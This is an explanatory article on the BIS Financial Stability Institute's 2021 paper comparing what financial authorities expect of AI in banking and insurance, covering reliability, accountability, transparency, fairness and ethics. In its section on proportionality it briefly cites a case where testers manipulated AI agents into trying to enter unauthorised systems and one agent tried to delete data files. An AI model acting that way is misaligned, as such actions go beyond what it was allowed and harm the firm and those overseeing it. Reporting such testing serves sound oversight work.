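# "Humans keeping AI in check": the BIS Financial Stability Institute's 2021 paper on what regulators expect of AI in finance

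## The paper, its authors and how they made the comparison

*Humans keeping AI in check* (2021), by Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong, is a paper about what financial authorities expect of banks and insurers that use artificial intelligence (AI). A financial authority is a public body that makes or enforces rules for banks, insurers or markets, such as a central bank or an insurance supervisor. In the three years before the paper came out, several authorities had published their early thinking on AI, each in its own terms. Prenio and Yong compared the texts from nine jurisdictions to find what they had in common and how much of it existing financial rules already required.

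Firms were turning to AI to score loan applicants, price insurance, advise small investors, process claims and identify suspicious payments. The two authors took their definition of AI from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It defines AI as the use of computational tools for tasks that traditionally needed human sophistication. Machine learning, the branch of AI that causes most of supervisors' difficulties, covers methods that improve through experience with little or no human intervention.

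### The institution behind the paper

Prenio and Yong worked at the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a unit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. The BIS supports cooperation among central banks and acts as a bank for them, but has no power over commercial banks. Its members are central banks in 63 jurisdictions, according to *2025 in review*, the BIS's account of the FSI's year. The BIS set up the FSI in 1998 with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees international standards for banks. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, the institute's mandate is to help supervisors around the world strengthen their financial systems, mainly by putting global standards into practice. Much of that work is teaching, through online courses, seminars and meetings, and the rest is largely publishing.

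The paper is number 35 in FSI Insights, a series on practical questions of regulation and supervision. Prenio and Yong wrote it for officials and hoped that authorities elsewhere might take ideas from the comparison. Fernando Restoy, then the FSI's chair, authorised publication, but a notice at the front attributes the views solely to the authors and warns that the BIS and the Basel-based committees may not share them. The paper doesn't bind authorities or banks, and far more influential bodies also lack that power. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the Board's decisions create no legal rights or obligations.

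The FSI has followed the paper with three more. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) updates the comparison. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) covers the difficulty of explaining what complex models do, and *In data we trust* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026) covers the data that AI systems use.

### What supervisors want from a credit-scoring model

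A bank might use a model to score people who apply for loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, existing debts and repayment record, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default within a year. The bank uses the estimate to approve or refuse the loan. It may also use the estimate to work out how much capital to hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

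Prudential supervision is meant to keep financial firms solvent and sound, so a prudential supervisor worries that the model may underestimate the risk of default. If it puts the chance of default at 2% when the true figure is 4%, the bank will charge too little for its loans and set aside too little capital across the whole loan book. Conduct supervision covers how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, so a conduct supervisor worries about the applicants. For instance, the model may lead the bank to reject creditworthy people because few of their neighbours ever got a loan, and the bank could do this for years and stay solvent.

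The two concerns overlap. Prenio and Yong point out that a public scandal over discrimination could drive away so many customers that the bank ran short of cash or capital. But the international banking standards concentrate on prudential matters and barely cover fairness, while the insurance standards call for fair treatment of customers because most insurance supervisors have an explicit conduct mandate. That difference explains much of what Prenio and Yong found.

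These standards come from standard-setting bodies, which are international committees that agree on rules for national authorities to adopt. The Basel Committee sets them for banks, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors sets them for insurers. Both bodies' standards already cover models in some detail. For example, under the Basel Core Principles, a bank that uses models to measure risk must meet its supervisor's standards for them, which include regular and independent validation and testing.

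Validation means checking whether a model is fit for the bank's use of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the usual requirement that validators be independent of the people who developed the model. In the credit-scoring case, the validators would first read the documentation, which should set out the theory behind the model, its assumptions and its known limits, and ask whether the approach suits its purpose. A score built on the records of salaried employees may be useless for the self-employed. They would also check the data for errors and gaps. They would then backtest the model by comparing its past predictions with what happened. If the bank had lent to 10,000 people with a predicted 2% chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would seldom move that number by more than 30 in either direction. So if 400 had defaulted,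 the validators would have to find out whether the model was wrong or whether something, perhaps a recession, had caused many borrowers to default together.

Backtesting can miss unfair lending decisions because the bank learns how its borrowers repaid but not how the applicants it refused would have done. A model that wrongly rejects a whole group can therefore still score very well on the test. Prenio and Yong cite a related example from the Luxembourg supervisor, in which an algorithm gives poor scores to people from groups that are scarce in its training data simply because such applicants received few loans in the past.

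Validation is one part of model risk management, a firm's controls for building, validating, approving and monitoring models to limit the harm from faulty ones. The board and senior management are ultimately responsible for these controls and must understand what they can and cannot conclude from a model's results. If a bank wants to use a model to calculate its regulatory capital, the supervisor may also have to approve the model.

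Supervisors developed all this around what Prenio and Yong call traditional models, which are financial models that use no AI or machine learning and that authorities have already examined or issued guidelines for. A scorecard that adds and subtracts points for income and missed payments at fixed weights is a clear example, while a neural network trained on a million past loans falls outside the definition. The boundary between the two kinds of model is unclear. The European Commission's proposed AI law of April 2021, one of the texts that Prenio and Yong compared, counted statistical approaches as AI, so under its definition even the scorecard might be an AI system. Crisanto and colleagues later warned that broad definitions may include basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years.

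The definition also guarantees that guidance for traditional models exists, because a model counts as traditional only if authorities have already dealt with it. But the claim that the same guidance fits AI could turn out to be false.

### Nineteen entries and four interviews

Yong gave the clearest statement of the project's purpose two months after publication, in *Beyond I, Robot* (2021), his written testimony for the US House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. He and Prenio had wanted to identify the regulatory themes emerging around AI, see whether authorities viewed those themes differently for AI than for traditional models, explore how existing international standards might apply, and examine what makes the themes hard to put into practice. Like the paper, the testimony gave his personal views.

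Yong counted 19 policy documents from 16 national or regional authorities and two international organisations. The paper's list has 19 numbered entries, but the entries for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office contain two texts each, so there are 21 separate documents.

| Jurisdiction | Entries | Issuers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 | European Commission; the Commission's expert group on AI; European Banking Authority (EBA); European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) | April 2019 to June 2021 |
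| France | 1 | Prudential Supervision and Resolution Authority (ACPR) | June 2020 |
| Germany | 2 | Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) | July 2018 and June 2021 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | November 2019 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | Financial Sector Supervisory Commission (CSSF) | December 2018 |
| Netherlands | 1 | Netherlands Bank | 2019 |
| Singapore | 1 | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | November 2018 |
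| United Kingdom | 2 | Information Commissioner's Office; Bank of England with the Financial Conduct Authority | October 2019 to July 2020 |
| United States | 3 | Treasury; insurance commissioners' association; several federal agencies jointly | July 2018 to March 2021 |
| International | 2 | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); G20 | May and June 2019 |

Most of these texts are discussion papers or statements of principle. The European Commission's text was a legislative proposal, still some way from being law. Some texts, such as those from the Information Commissioner's Office and the OECD, apply to banks and insurers only because they cover every industry.

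Prenio and Yong also interviewed four authorities: the EBA, EIOPA, the MAS and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. They do not say which statements came from which interviews. For example, they write that some authorities were thinking of requiring a board-approved AI strategy from firms that use AI beyond certain thresholds, but not which authorities or how seriously they were considering it. They also report that firms wanted more concrete guidance, though they interviewed no firms. For the 2024 follow-up, the account of how financial institutions use AI drew on discussions with those institutions.

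Prenio and Yong concluded from this material that authorities were converging on five principles: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Existing standards, laws and guidance could deal with most of the issues. Fairness was the main exception, because some countries' consumer protection laws do not explicitly forbid discrimination. The authorities' texts on AI also emphasise human intervention more than the rules for traditional models do. Prenio and Yong recommended stricter requirements where a model can do more harm, closer coordination between prudential and conduct authorities, and eventually international guidance from the standard-setting bodies.

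In his testimony, Yong said there might be scope to do more on both fairness and ethics, whereas the paper had singled out fairness. Representative Sylvia Garcia sent him written questions, but only one member of the task force put a question to him by name during the hearing, which was held by video. The transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), records Representative Barry Loudermilk asking whether keeping records while an algorithm is being built helps with accountability and transparency. Yong replied that there is no transparency without record-keeping, and that without transparency nobody can easily judge whether a model is reliable or biased. The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, had asked other witnesses whether lawmakers should demand more of AI than of people. In their paper, Prenio and Yong wanted the same standard for decisions by AI, traditional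 models and human beings.

### How far the comparison reaches

Prenio and Yong compared documents, so they could show what authorities had written by the middle of 2021 and where the wording overlapped with older standards, but not what banks did. For example, if an authority writes that a refused loan applicant should be able to appeal, the document doesn't show whether any bank set up an appeals desk, how many people used it, or whether anyone got a loan as a result. They also could not have measured the effect of the guidance, because much of it was only a year or two old and some was still out for consultation.

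The agreement among the 19 texts is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. Ten of them come from the European Union or four of its member states, and two more come from the UK, which left the EU only in 2020. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's. Some of the agreement among bodies that read each other's drafts and work under the same laws comes from borrowing. Prenio and Yong call their material "a selection" but give no criteria for choosing it. Every jurisdiction on the list is rich, although they thought international standards would be particularly helpful to places just starting to digitalise their financial sectors. For the 2024 update, Crisanto and colleagues also looked at guidance from Brazil, China and Qatar.

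Authorities use different words for similar ideas and group them differently, and Prenio and Yong acknowledge that the division into five principles rests on their own judgment. This affects their main finding, because the size of the gap in banking standards depends partly on how problems are classified. Suppose the credit-scoring model is accurate overall but makes twice as many mistakes about young applicants as about older ones. If that counts as a reliability problem, the validation rules already go some way towards catching it, but if it counts as a fairness problem, it falls into the gap. The observation that banking standards contain little about discrimination holds under either classification.

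The paper appeared in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 brought generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, to the general public. When Prenio and Yong gave the customer-support chatbot as their example of a low-impact use, they meant a program that answered basic queries.

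## What the authorities asked for under the five principles

Almost none of the texts that Prenio and Yong compared were legally binding in 2021. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) came closest to giving an instruction when it wrote to the chief executives of all its banks twice within five days. HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains 12 principles that it expected banks to take into account. HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019) followed with principles on how banks should treat customers. HKMA (2024) later attached these principles to a circular on generative AI.

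Other authorities were more tentative. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) in November 2018. Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018) describes them as guidelines for firms to consider, and probably the first on AI from any central bank or financial regulator. In Germany, BaFin's *Big data and artificial intelligence* (2021) offers "preliminary ideas" for minimum requirements. Van der Burgt's *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* (2019), written for the Netherlands Bank (DNB), put 17 principles up for discussion. Prenio and Yong date that paper to July 2019 in one place and November in another. July is correct, since Clifford Chance's *AI in the Dutch financial sector* (2019) gives 25 July and the Dutch banks' association (NVB) had replied by 18 October in its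 *Response to the DNB discussion paper General Principles* (2019).

Luxembourg's supervisor, the CSSF, said in its *White Paper* (2018) that the study was not binding. EIOPA's *Artificial intelligence governance principles* (2021), which cover insurance, were written by a consultative expert group. They are also non-binding, but lawyers at CMS Law-Now (2021) advised insurers to read them as a sign of where regulation was heading.

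| Authority | Kind of text | A demand that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| MAS (Singapore) | Principles for firms to consider | Channels for customers to enquire, appeal and request a review |
| HKMA (Hong Kong) | Two circulars to all banks | Telling customers beforehand that a service runs on AI |
| DNB (Netherlands) | Discussion paper | An ethical code that covers whether to use AI at all |
| BaFin (Germany) | Preliminary ideas for minimum requirements | Statistical checks to rule out discrimination |
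| CSSF (Luxembourg) | White paper | Challenging the use of personal data as an input |
| ACPR (France) | Discussion paper, open to consultation | Checking that a model stays stable as its input data change |
| EIOPA (EU insurance) | Expert group's report | Pricing factors with a causal link to risk as well as a correlation |

### Reliability

Authorities wanted much the same checks on AI as on traditional models: validation, measures of accuracy, regular updating and good data. But Prenio and Yong found that the reason for the checks was different in the texts on AI, mainly to protect customers from inaccurate models, since they may suffer discrimination because of flawed data or methods.

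AI also makes the old checks harder to apply, because a model that keeps learning may no longer match the version that validators approved. BaFin warned that frequent recalibration blurs the line between adjusting a model and validating it. It wanted firms to schedule revalidations and list the events that would trigger an extra one, such as an economic shock or a systematic change in the input data. The ACPR proposed stability as one of four criteria for evaluating an algorithm, since performance can decay when new applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data.

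Some authorities wanted firms to prepare for a model's failure. The HKMA wanted banks to be able to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on staff or conventional processes. DNB suggested setting minimum and maximum values for a model's outputs, having an expert take over when an output falls outside them, and regularly comparing important AI models with conventional ones. BaFin considered a motor insurer that sets discounts from live driving data. If the data feed breaks down, the insurer must have another way to record the driving or give customers a general discount until the feed returns.

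The texts also differ in strictness. BaFin wanted someone outside the modelling team to perform, or at least examine, every first validation, while the HKMA called the involvement of an independent party "preferable".

### Accountability, inside the firm and towards customers

A bank's board and senior management are accountable for its traditional models, and every authority that addressed the matter extended this to AI. MAS added that firms are as accountable for models they buy as for those they build. DNB wanted one or more board members to have final accountability and, under a separate heading on skills, said that directors, risk managers and ordinary users of AI all need training. Responsibility is less clear lower down the hierarchy. Prenio and Yong ask whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should answer for an algorithm that systematically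 refuses black applicants from a certain postcode.

The Basel rules for traditional credit models treat staff overrides as departures to monitor, so a bank records them and tracks how those decisions turn out. The texts on AI instead treat human intervention as a necessary protection against unfair or unethical results. Prenio and Yong distinguish a human-in-the-loop, who intervenes in the decision cycle, from a human-on-the-loop, who intervenes during design and in later reviews. In BaFin's example of a human-in-the-loop, a bank uses machine learning to search companies' annual reports for keywords that bear on their creditworthiness. If the result differs greatly from the bank's established rating, a credit analyst makes the final decision and needs to see which keywords influenced the result.

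The larger addition was external accountability, a firm's duty to let data subjects (the people whose data the model uses, such as loan applicants) ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and have them reviewed. The full text of FEAT, reproduced in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, has two principles on this: firms should provide channels for enquiries, appeals and reviews, and reviewers should consider any relevant extra data that the customer supplies and the firm can verify. If a bank's model refused a freelance translator a loan because her income was irregular, she could ask what data the bank used, appeal, and send three years of tax returns. The bank would check the returns and take them into account when it reconsidered the decision.

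Prenio and Yong point out that the practice isn't wholly new, since Americans have a legal right to see their credit reports and have mistakes fixed. That right covers only part of what MAS wanted. It would help the translator if the agency had recorded somebody else's missed payment against her name, but her file may be accurate, and her complaint is about how the lender's model assessed it. A FEAT review covers the decision itself. Unlike the American right, though, the FEAT principles were voluntary, and they don't set a deadline for a review or specify who should carry it out. DNB did specify that an expert in the field should verify or adjust the decision and explain it, on request and "where appropriate". The HKMA wanted complaint and redress procedures to be accessible and fair.

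### Transparency

Prenio and Yong divide transparency into explainability, auditability and disclosure to data subjects. Supervisors already expected traditional models to be explainable and auditable, while disclosure seemed specific to AI.

Explainability is the extent to which a person can be told how a model reached its output. The HKMA wanted the level of explainability to be proportionate to the importance of the application. The CSSF wanted firms to plan for explainability from the design phase. According to Finadium's *Lux regulator warns that AI should be explainable by design*, it also wanted them to isolate the main factors behind a decision even when the algorithm can't be fully transparent. Van der Burgt distinguishes a global explanation, which shows how the inputs contribute to a model's results overall, from a local one, which shows how an individual result responds to changes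 in the inputs. For a credit model, the global explanation might be that missed payments carry the most weight, and a local one might be that a particular applicant would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt. DNB would let a bank favour accuracy over explainability if the bank documented its reasons and someone at the right level approved.

Auditability means keeping enough of a record for someone else to check. The HKMA asked banks to build logs into their systems at the design stage and keep the logs long enough for an audit. BaFin wanted documentation of how a model was chosen, calibrated, trained and validated, including the reasons for accepting a complex one. Under DNB's principles, a bank would also archive the original training data.

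Authorities disagreed most over disclosure. The OECD and the G20 call for plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision, so that people can challenge it. MAS asked firms to mention their use of AI in general communications, and to explain on request what data they had used, how the data affected the decision and what the consequences might be. The HKMA went further, asking banks to tell customers about the AI and its risks before providing the service. DNB's two transparency principles cover openness inside the firm and the traceability of results, and nowhere in its 17 principles does DNB ask firms to tell customers that they use AI. This matters because firms may not volunteer the information. In an article on credit decisions, BaFin writes that banks do not tell clients when they use machine learning to process loan applications.

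Both Asian authorities limited how much transparency they expected. The HKMA did not require explanations for systems that detect fraud and money laundering, presumably because they would help fraudsters. MAS warned that too much transparency could confuse customers or let them manipulate a model, and it did not expect firms to disclose source code or intellectual property, as OpenGov Asia reports.

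### Fairness without a definition

Supervisors had seldom applied fairness explicitly to traditional models. The texts on AI stress it heavily but rarely define it, and Prenio and Yong call the concept "somewhat nebulous". The authorities mostly equated fairness with preventing biases that lead to discriminatory outcomes. This leaves open which kinds of discrimination are unacceptable, because the purpose of a credit model is to discriminate between people who will repay and people who won't. Some biases may be worth keeping, such as one that gives careful drivers lower premiums.

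The authorities asked for different things under fairness. MAS asked firms not to systematically disadvantage any individual or group without justification, and to justify their use of personal attributes. BaFin noted that the law forbids firms to use some characteristics in certain financial services, and warned that using a proxy for one of them carries the same risk. In Hong Kong, fairness included access to basic banking services, attention to customers' digital literacy, and the possibility of manual intervention against irresponsible lending, so a bank could treat customers unfairly by lending to them too readily. EIOPA's expert group wanted factors in insurance pricing to have a causal link to risk. A surname would fail that test even if people with that surname crashed more often.

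Researchers have produced more than 20 formal definitions of fairness, and several of them can conflict, so mathematics doesn't settle the matter. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people apply for the same loan. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it is fair by any measure that compares mistakes. But it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so it is unfair by a measure that compares approval rates.

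The bank could equalise the rates by approving 65 people in each group. It would still make 130 loans, but it would refuse 15 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 15 people in B who will default. The borrowers who default may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. A creditworthy applicant would now have an 81% chance of a loan in A (65 out of 80) and a 100% chance in B.

Real models make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose a model approves 90% of the good borrowers and 20% of the future defaulters in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In A it approves 72 good borrowers and 4 defaulters, and in B it approves 45 good borrowers and 10 defaulters. About 5% of the approved borrowers in A will default, against 18% in B. A bank that charged them all the same interest would use money from A to cover losses in B.

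A better model would make fewer mistakes but leave the gap in approval rates, which comes from the difference in repayment. Whether the bank should correct for that difference depends partly on its cause. If people in B repay less often because employers have long underpaid them, an accurate model adds to that injustice by refusing them loans more often.

### Who should choose the definition

DNB let firms choose their own definition of fairness. A bank would say whether it meant fairness between groups or between individuals, turn this into a measure such as the rate of wrongful refusals, and document the accuracy it had given up. It would also consider whether its process was fair, meaning which inputs it used, especially personal attributes.

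MAS gave firms more help with this than the other authorities did. It convened the Veritas consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, which worked out how a bank could test a system against FEAT. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides by an MAS official (Li, 2021), lists the method's five parts. The people responsible for a system describe its objectives, examine its data and models for unintended bias, measure disadvantage, justify the use of personal attributes and examine how they monitor the system. They also choose how to measure disadvantage and defend that choice.

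McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, argues for this freedom. His employer, the Gradient Institute, helped to design the method. He argues that every measure of fairness reflects an ethical position, and that reasonable people differ. In hiring, for example, some defend gender quotas and others defend hiding the applicant's gender, and the two methods select different people. A single measure for all systems would ignore these disagreements and each system's circumstances. He concludes that a system's owners should "stake a claim" about what is fair, and that an independent assessor should judge from their answers to 18 questions whether the system meets that standard.

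The method starts from harms and benefits. In one case study, the consortium used synthetic data to measure how much marketing a personal loan raised the default rate compared with customers who had come in unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. McCalman concedes that most standard measures count every harm as equal, although a cancelled credit card may hurt a poor customer much more than a rich one.

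Prenio and Yong thought it appropriate for some supervisors to leave the definition to firms, but they worried that some firms would struggle to produce one and that the results could fall short of what consumers expect. In the invented example, the bank with the perfect model has good reason to choose a measure based on mistakes, because it would pass that test while rejecting half of the applications from group B.

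McCalman answers that banks can share parts of the assessment with the people affected, regulators and the public, who can then dispute the definition. But the assessments were voluntary and contain information that banks guard closely, which is why the published case studies used synthetic and open data. Outsiders could dispute a bank's definition only if the bank chose to reveal it. The argument for letting firms choose a measure is strong, but it doesn't justify letting them choose in private. MAS kept its approach, and its announcement in Mondo Visione (2022) presents an improved method for firms to define their own fairness objectives.

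### Ethics

Prenio and Yong use "ethics" to cover harm to customers from any cause, including exploitation and the use of illegally obtained information. Supervisors had rarely applied ethics or fairness explicitly to traditional models.

MAS asked firms to keep their use of AI in line with their own ethical standards, which requires little of a firm with low standards. It also asked them to hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones. DNB wanted firms to do more than comply with the law. It said a firm's policy should contain criteria for deciding which processes are suitable for AI, and that staff should be able to take concerns to an ethics commission or a similar body. DNB also wanted firms to make sure their systems do not exploit customers' psychological biases in ways that harm those customers financially.

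The German and Luxembourg supervisors were more concerned about personal data. BaFin's 2018 report described how a model might infer a coming change in a customer's life from their spending, even though the bank had never collected data on it. The customer might then lose access to a service without suspecting why. BaFin suggested preserving freedom of choice by offering products that need less personal data.

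### Agreement in words and in demands

Some of the shared wording can be traced to its source. BaFin's 2018 report allowed managers no "black box excuses", as Nikolova reported at the time in *Senior management to be responsible for processes based on big data*. A year later, the HKMA used nearly the same phrase in both of its circulars and acknowledged that it had considered the principles of leading overseas authorities. Van der Burgt credits FEAT as a partial inspiration, and DNB's sentence on extra data from customers repeats MAS's almost word for word.

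Authorities can also ask for the same thing under different headings, so Prenio and Yong were right to look at the content of each principle as well as its name. MAS has no heading for reliability, but asks for regular validation under fairness. The European Commission's expert group treats the ability to contest a decision as a "procedural" part of fairness, while MAS puts it under accountability. Milliman's *Artificial intelligence governance principles* lists the six principles of EIOPA's group, which include human oversight and record keeping but have no separate heading for ethics or accountability.

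In substance, the authorities agree most on senior management's responsibility, validation before and after launch, and adequate records, all of which banks already knew from traditional models. They agree much less on the newer demands. For example, under the HKMA's principles, a bank should tell a loan applicant about the AI before providing the service. A general notice might satisfy MAS, and DNB's principles would not require even that.

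The authorities told Prenio and Yong that the common principles were well understood and that there was little need for more high-level standards. That is hard to accept for fairness, because several of these authorities would each ask a bank a different question about the model with approval rates of 80% and 50%. MAS would want the bank to justify any systematic disadvantage to group B, BaFin would want to know whether a forbidden characteristic or a stand-in for one caused the gap, and DNB would ask how the bank itself had defined fairness.

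## Whether existing financial rules are enough

To judge how much of what the authorities wanted was new, Prenio and Yong took the five principles in turn and looked for international standards that a supervisor could already use for each. Simplified, their matches look like this:

| Principle | Standards for banks | Standards for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Basel Core Principle 15 (risk management); principles on risk data; conditions for capital models; stress testing | Insurance Core Principles 16 (risk management) and 17 (capital); rules for valuing reserves |
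| Accountability | Basel Core Principles 14 (corporate governance) and 15; conditions for capital models; stress testing | Insurance Core Principles 7 (corporate governance) and 17; rules for valuing reserves |
| Transparency | Conditions for capital models; stress testing | Insurance Core Principle 17; rules for valuing reserves |
| Fairness | None | Insurance Core Principle 19 (conduct of business); a standard for boards of international groups |
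| Ethics | Basel Core Principle 29 (abuse of financial services); principles on governance, operational risk and compliance | Insurance Core Principles 5 (suitability of persons), 7 and 8 (internal controls) |

Existing rules match the expectations for AI most closely on reliability. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank calculates its capital requirement from its own estimates of default risk. It must show that its method is sound and predicts well, check that the input data are accurate, complete and appropriate, and validate the model regularly. These requirements apply whether the model is a points-based scorecard or a neural network.

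The same approach covers much of accountability. The bank needs written guidance on how staff combine their judgment with the model's result, and people must review the ratings for errors caused by the model's known weaknesses. The bank must document the model even if a supplier built it. Insurers that use their own capital models have similar duties under Insurance Core Principle 17, which includes a "use test" of how the model fits into the insurer's risk management and governance.

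The ethics standards are mostly about people. Under them, boards adopt codes of conduct, arrange staff training and set an example of honesty. A supervisor could invoke the standards against a bank that knowingly deployed an exploitative model, but they would be little help in recognising such a model.

Some of the list is out of date. One of the capital approaches that Prenio and Yong cited, for operational risk, was due to be dropped from the Basel framework by 2023. The Basel Committee revised the Core Principles in April 2024, but there are still 29, and none is devoted to the fair treatment of customers.

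A match in the table also doesn't mean the standard covers everything the authorities asked for under that heading. The transparency standards require banks to document their capital models for supervisors and auditors, but not to explain a refusal to a loan applicant. The accountability standards assign responsibility inside the firm but don't give the applicant a way to appeal. Prenio and Yong noticed that disclosure to customers seemed specific to AI, yet they concluded that only fairness was "unique or explicit to AI". On their own evidence, the gap in banking standards is wider and includes much of what a bank owes the people its models assess.

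### Why banking standards stop short of fairness

Insurance Core Principle 19 requires insurers to treat customers with due care, to have policies for treating them fairly, and to consider the interests of different types of consumers when designing and selling products. Boards of internationally active insurance groups must also take fair treatment into account in their business strategy. These requirements do not amount to a ban on discrimination, because an insurer could deal carefully and politely with every customer while its pricing model overcharged one group.

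Prenio and Yong found only indirect connections to fairness in the banking standards. A bank that uses the internal ratings-based approach must check that its data are appropriate for assigning ratings, and a supervisor might argue that data that serve as a proxy for race are inappropriate. General governance standards call for checks and balances in decision-making, which could also cover fairness, though that had never been their focus.

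Consumer protection law differs from country to country. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. South Africa and the EU have comparable protections. Elsewhere, the law may cover fair treatment without mentioning discrimination. When Ardic, Ibrahim and Mylenko surveyed consumer protection laws in 2011, they treated limits on deceptive advertising, abusive debt collection, high-pressure selling and breaches of confidentiality as the basics of fair treatment. These limits would not stop a bank from refusing every applicant from an ethnic minority.

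Prenio and Yong therefore suggested making non-discrimination an explicit aim of the law. This would give authorities a foundation for defining fairness and a legal basis for issuing guidance on AI. That matters most to prudential supervisors, because fairness usually lies outside their remit. The proposed remedy for the main gap was thus a technology-neutral rule that would hold a loan officer, a scorecard and a neural network to the same standard.

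However, an explicit ban on discrimination would only partly solve the problem. A list of protected characteristics would specify which groups a bank may not disadvantage, but not whether the bank should compare their approval rates or the model's errors for each group, and these measures of fairness can conflict.

### A chatbot, a credit model and a capital model

Prenio and Yong proposed applying proportionality to AI by sorting systems according to whether customers deal with them and how much is at stake, so that not every system would face the strictest requirements.

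All three systems are subject to general governance and risk management guidelines, data privacy law and ordinary prudential supervision. The first is a chatbot that answers basic questions. Because it deals with customers, the bank must also meet requirements on fairness, ethics and data privacy. It can do customers little harm, so conduct supervisors cover it in their general work.

The second system assesses whether applicants are creditworthy. The bank faces stricter requirements for this system under all five principles, including accountability and transparency towards applicants. Conduct supervisors examine the model more closely and include it in industry-wide reviews.

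The third calculates regulatory capital. Customers never deal with it, but the bank needs the supervisor's approval to use it. The requirements on reliability, accountability and transparency are stricter than the baseline, though the bank does not have to explain it to customers. Prudential supervisors carry out the closer checks.

The scheme is harder to apply to some other systems than to these examples. A bank may use one model both to approve loans and to calculate capital, which puts it in two categories with two sets of supervisors. A fraud detection system is in the lowest category if customers never see it and no supervisor has to approve it, even though a false alarm could freeze someone's account.

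AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are a further problem for the scheme. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from a large life insurer in which testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Under the 2021 scheme, an agent confined to internal administration would get only the base treatment.

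Prenio and Yong offered the EU's proposed AI law as an example of a similar approach. Their main text wrongly gives the administration of justice as an example of a prohibited use of AI, while their annex correctly lists it as high-risk. The proposed bans covered uses such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public authorities. The error makes no difference to banks, because both passages list credit scoring as high-risk.

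### Clarify the old rules, write guidance or pass a law

In their 2024 update, Crisanto, Prenio, Yong and colleagues still thought that financial regulation broadly contained the common principles. They suggested that this was why most financial authorities had issued no separate rules on AI. They also cited an early 2024 OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions, most of which planned no new rules on AI in finance in the near future. The survey is good evidence of what authorities intended, but an authority might also hold back because it lacks staff or is waiting for others to act first.

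The update nevertheless listed six areas where authorities might need to clarify, revise or add rules: governance, skills, model risk management, data, new types of firms and business arrangements, and outside suppliers. Some of these require more than clarification. In "banking as a service", for example, a licensed bank provides loans or accounts through another company's app. If that company uses a third firm's AI to screen applicants, a supervisor may struggle to establish who is accountable. A supervisor may also lack the legal power to directly oversee the few large technology firms that dominate cloud and AI services, and reinterpreting the rules for banks cannot give it that power.

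This was a change of view from 2021, when Prenio and Yong wrote that existing laws, standards and guidance "sufficiently cover" data privacy and dependence on third parties, with a caveat about the concentration of suppliers. By 2024, data and suppliers were both on the list of areas to re-examine. In March 2026, the FSI published a paper on data, *In data we trust*, with a focus on generative AI. The paper treats privacy, quality and security as familiar problems made worse by reliance on a few suppliers, and identifies areas that could benefit from more tailored guidance by supervisors.

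Industry bodies prefer to keep the existing approach. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) says international work on AI should remain principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. GFMA also welcomes the recognition that firms can adapt existing processes, and warns against fragmented regulation. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports similar support for a non-prescriptive approach from the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance. These bodies know the cost of duplicate rules, but they represent firms that would have to pay to comply with new ones, so their support is weak evidence that customers are well protected.

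Singapore's MAS decided that finance needed its own guidance on AI, even though the FEAT principles were already in place. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that MAS reviewed key banks' use of AI in 2024 and based its draft guidelines on that review and on discussions with firms. MAS published the draft in November 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes it as a complement to FEAT.

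Much of the draft concerned basic controls. Firms would identify where they used AI, keep an accurate inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. The inventory matters because a bank can't validate a model that its risk department doesn't know about. The ratings would suit the fraud detection system better than the 2021 scheme does, because they don't depend on whether customers see the system.

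MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The 2027 phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase covers controls over the AI life cycle and firms' capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

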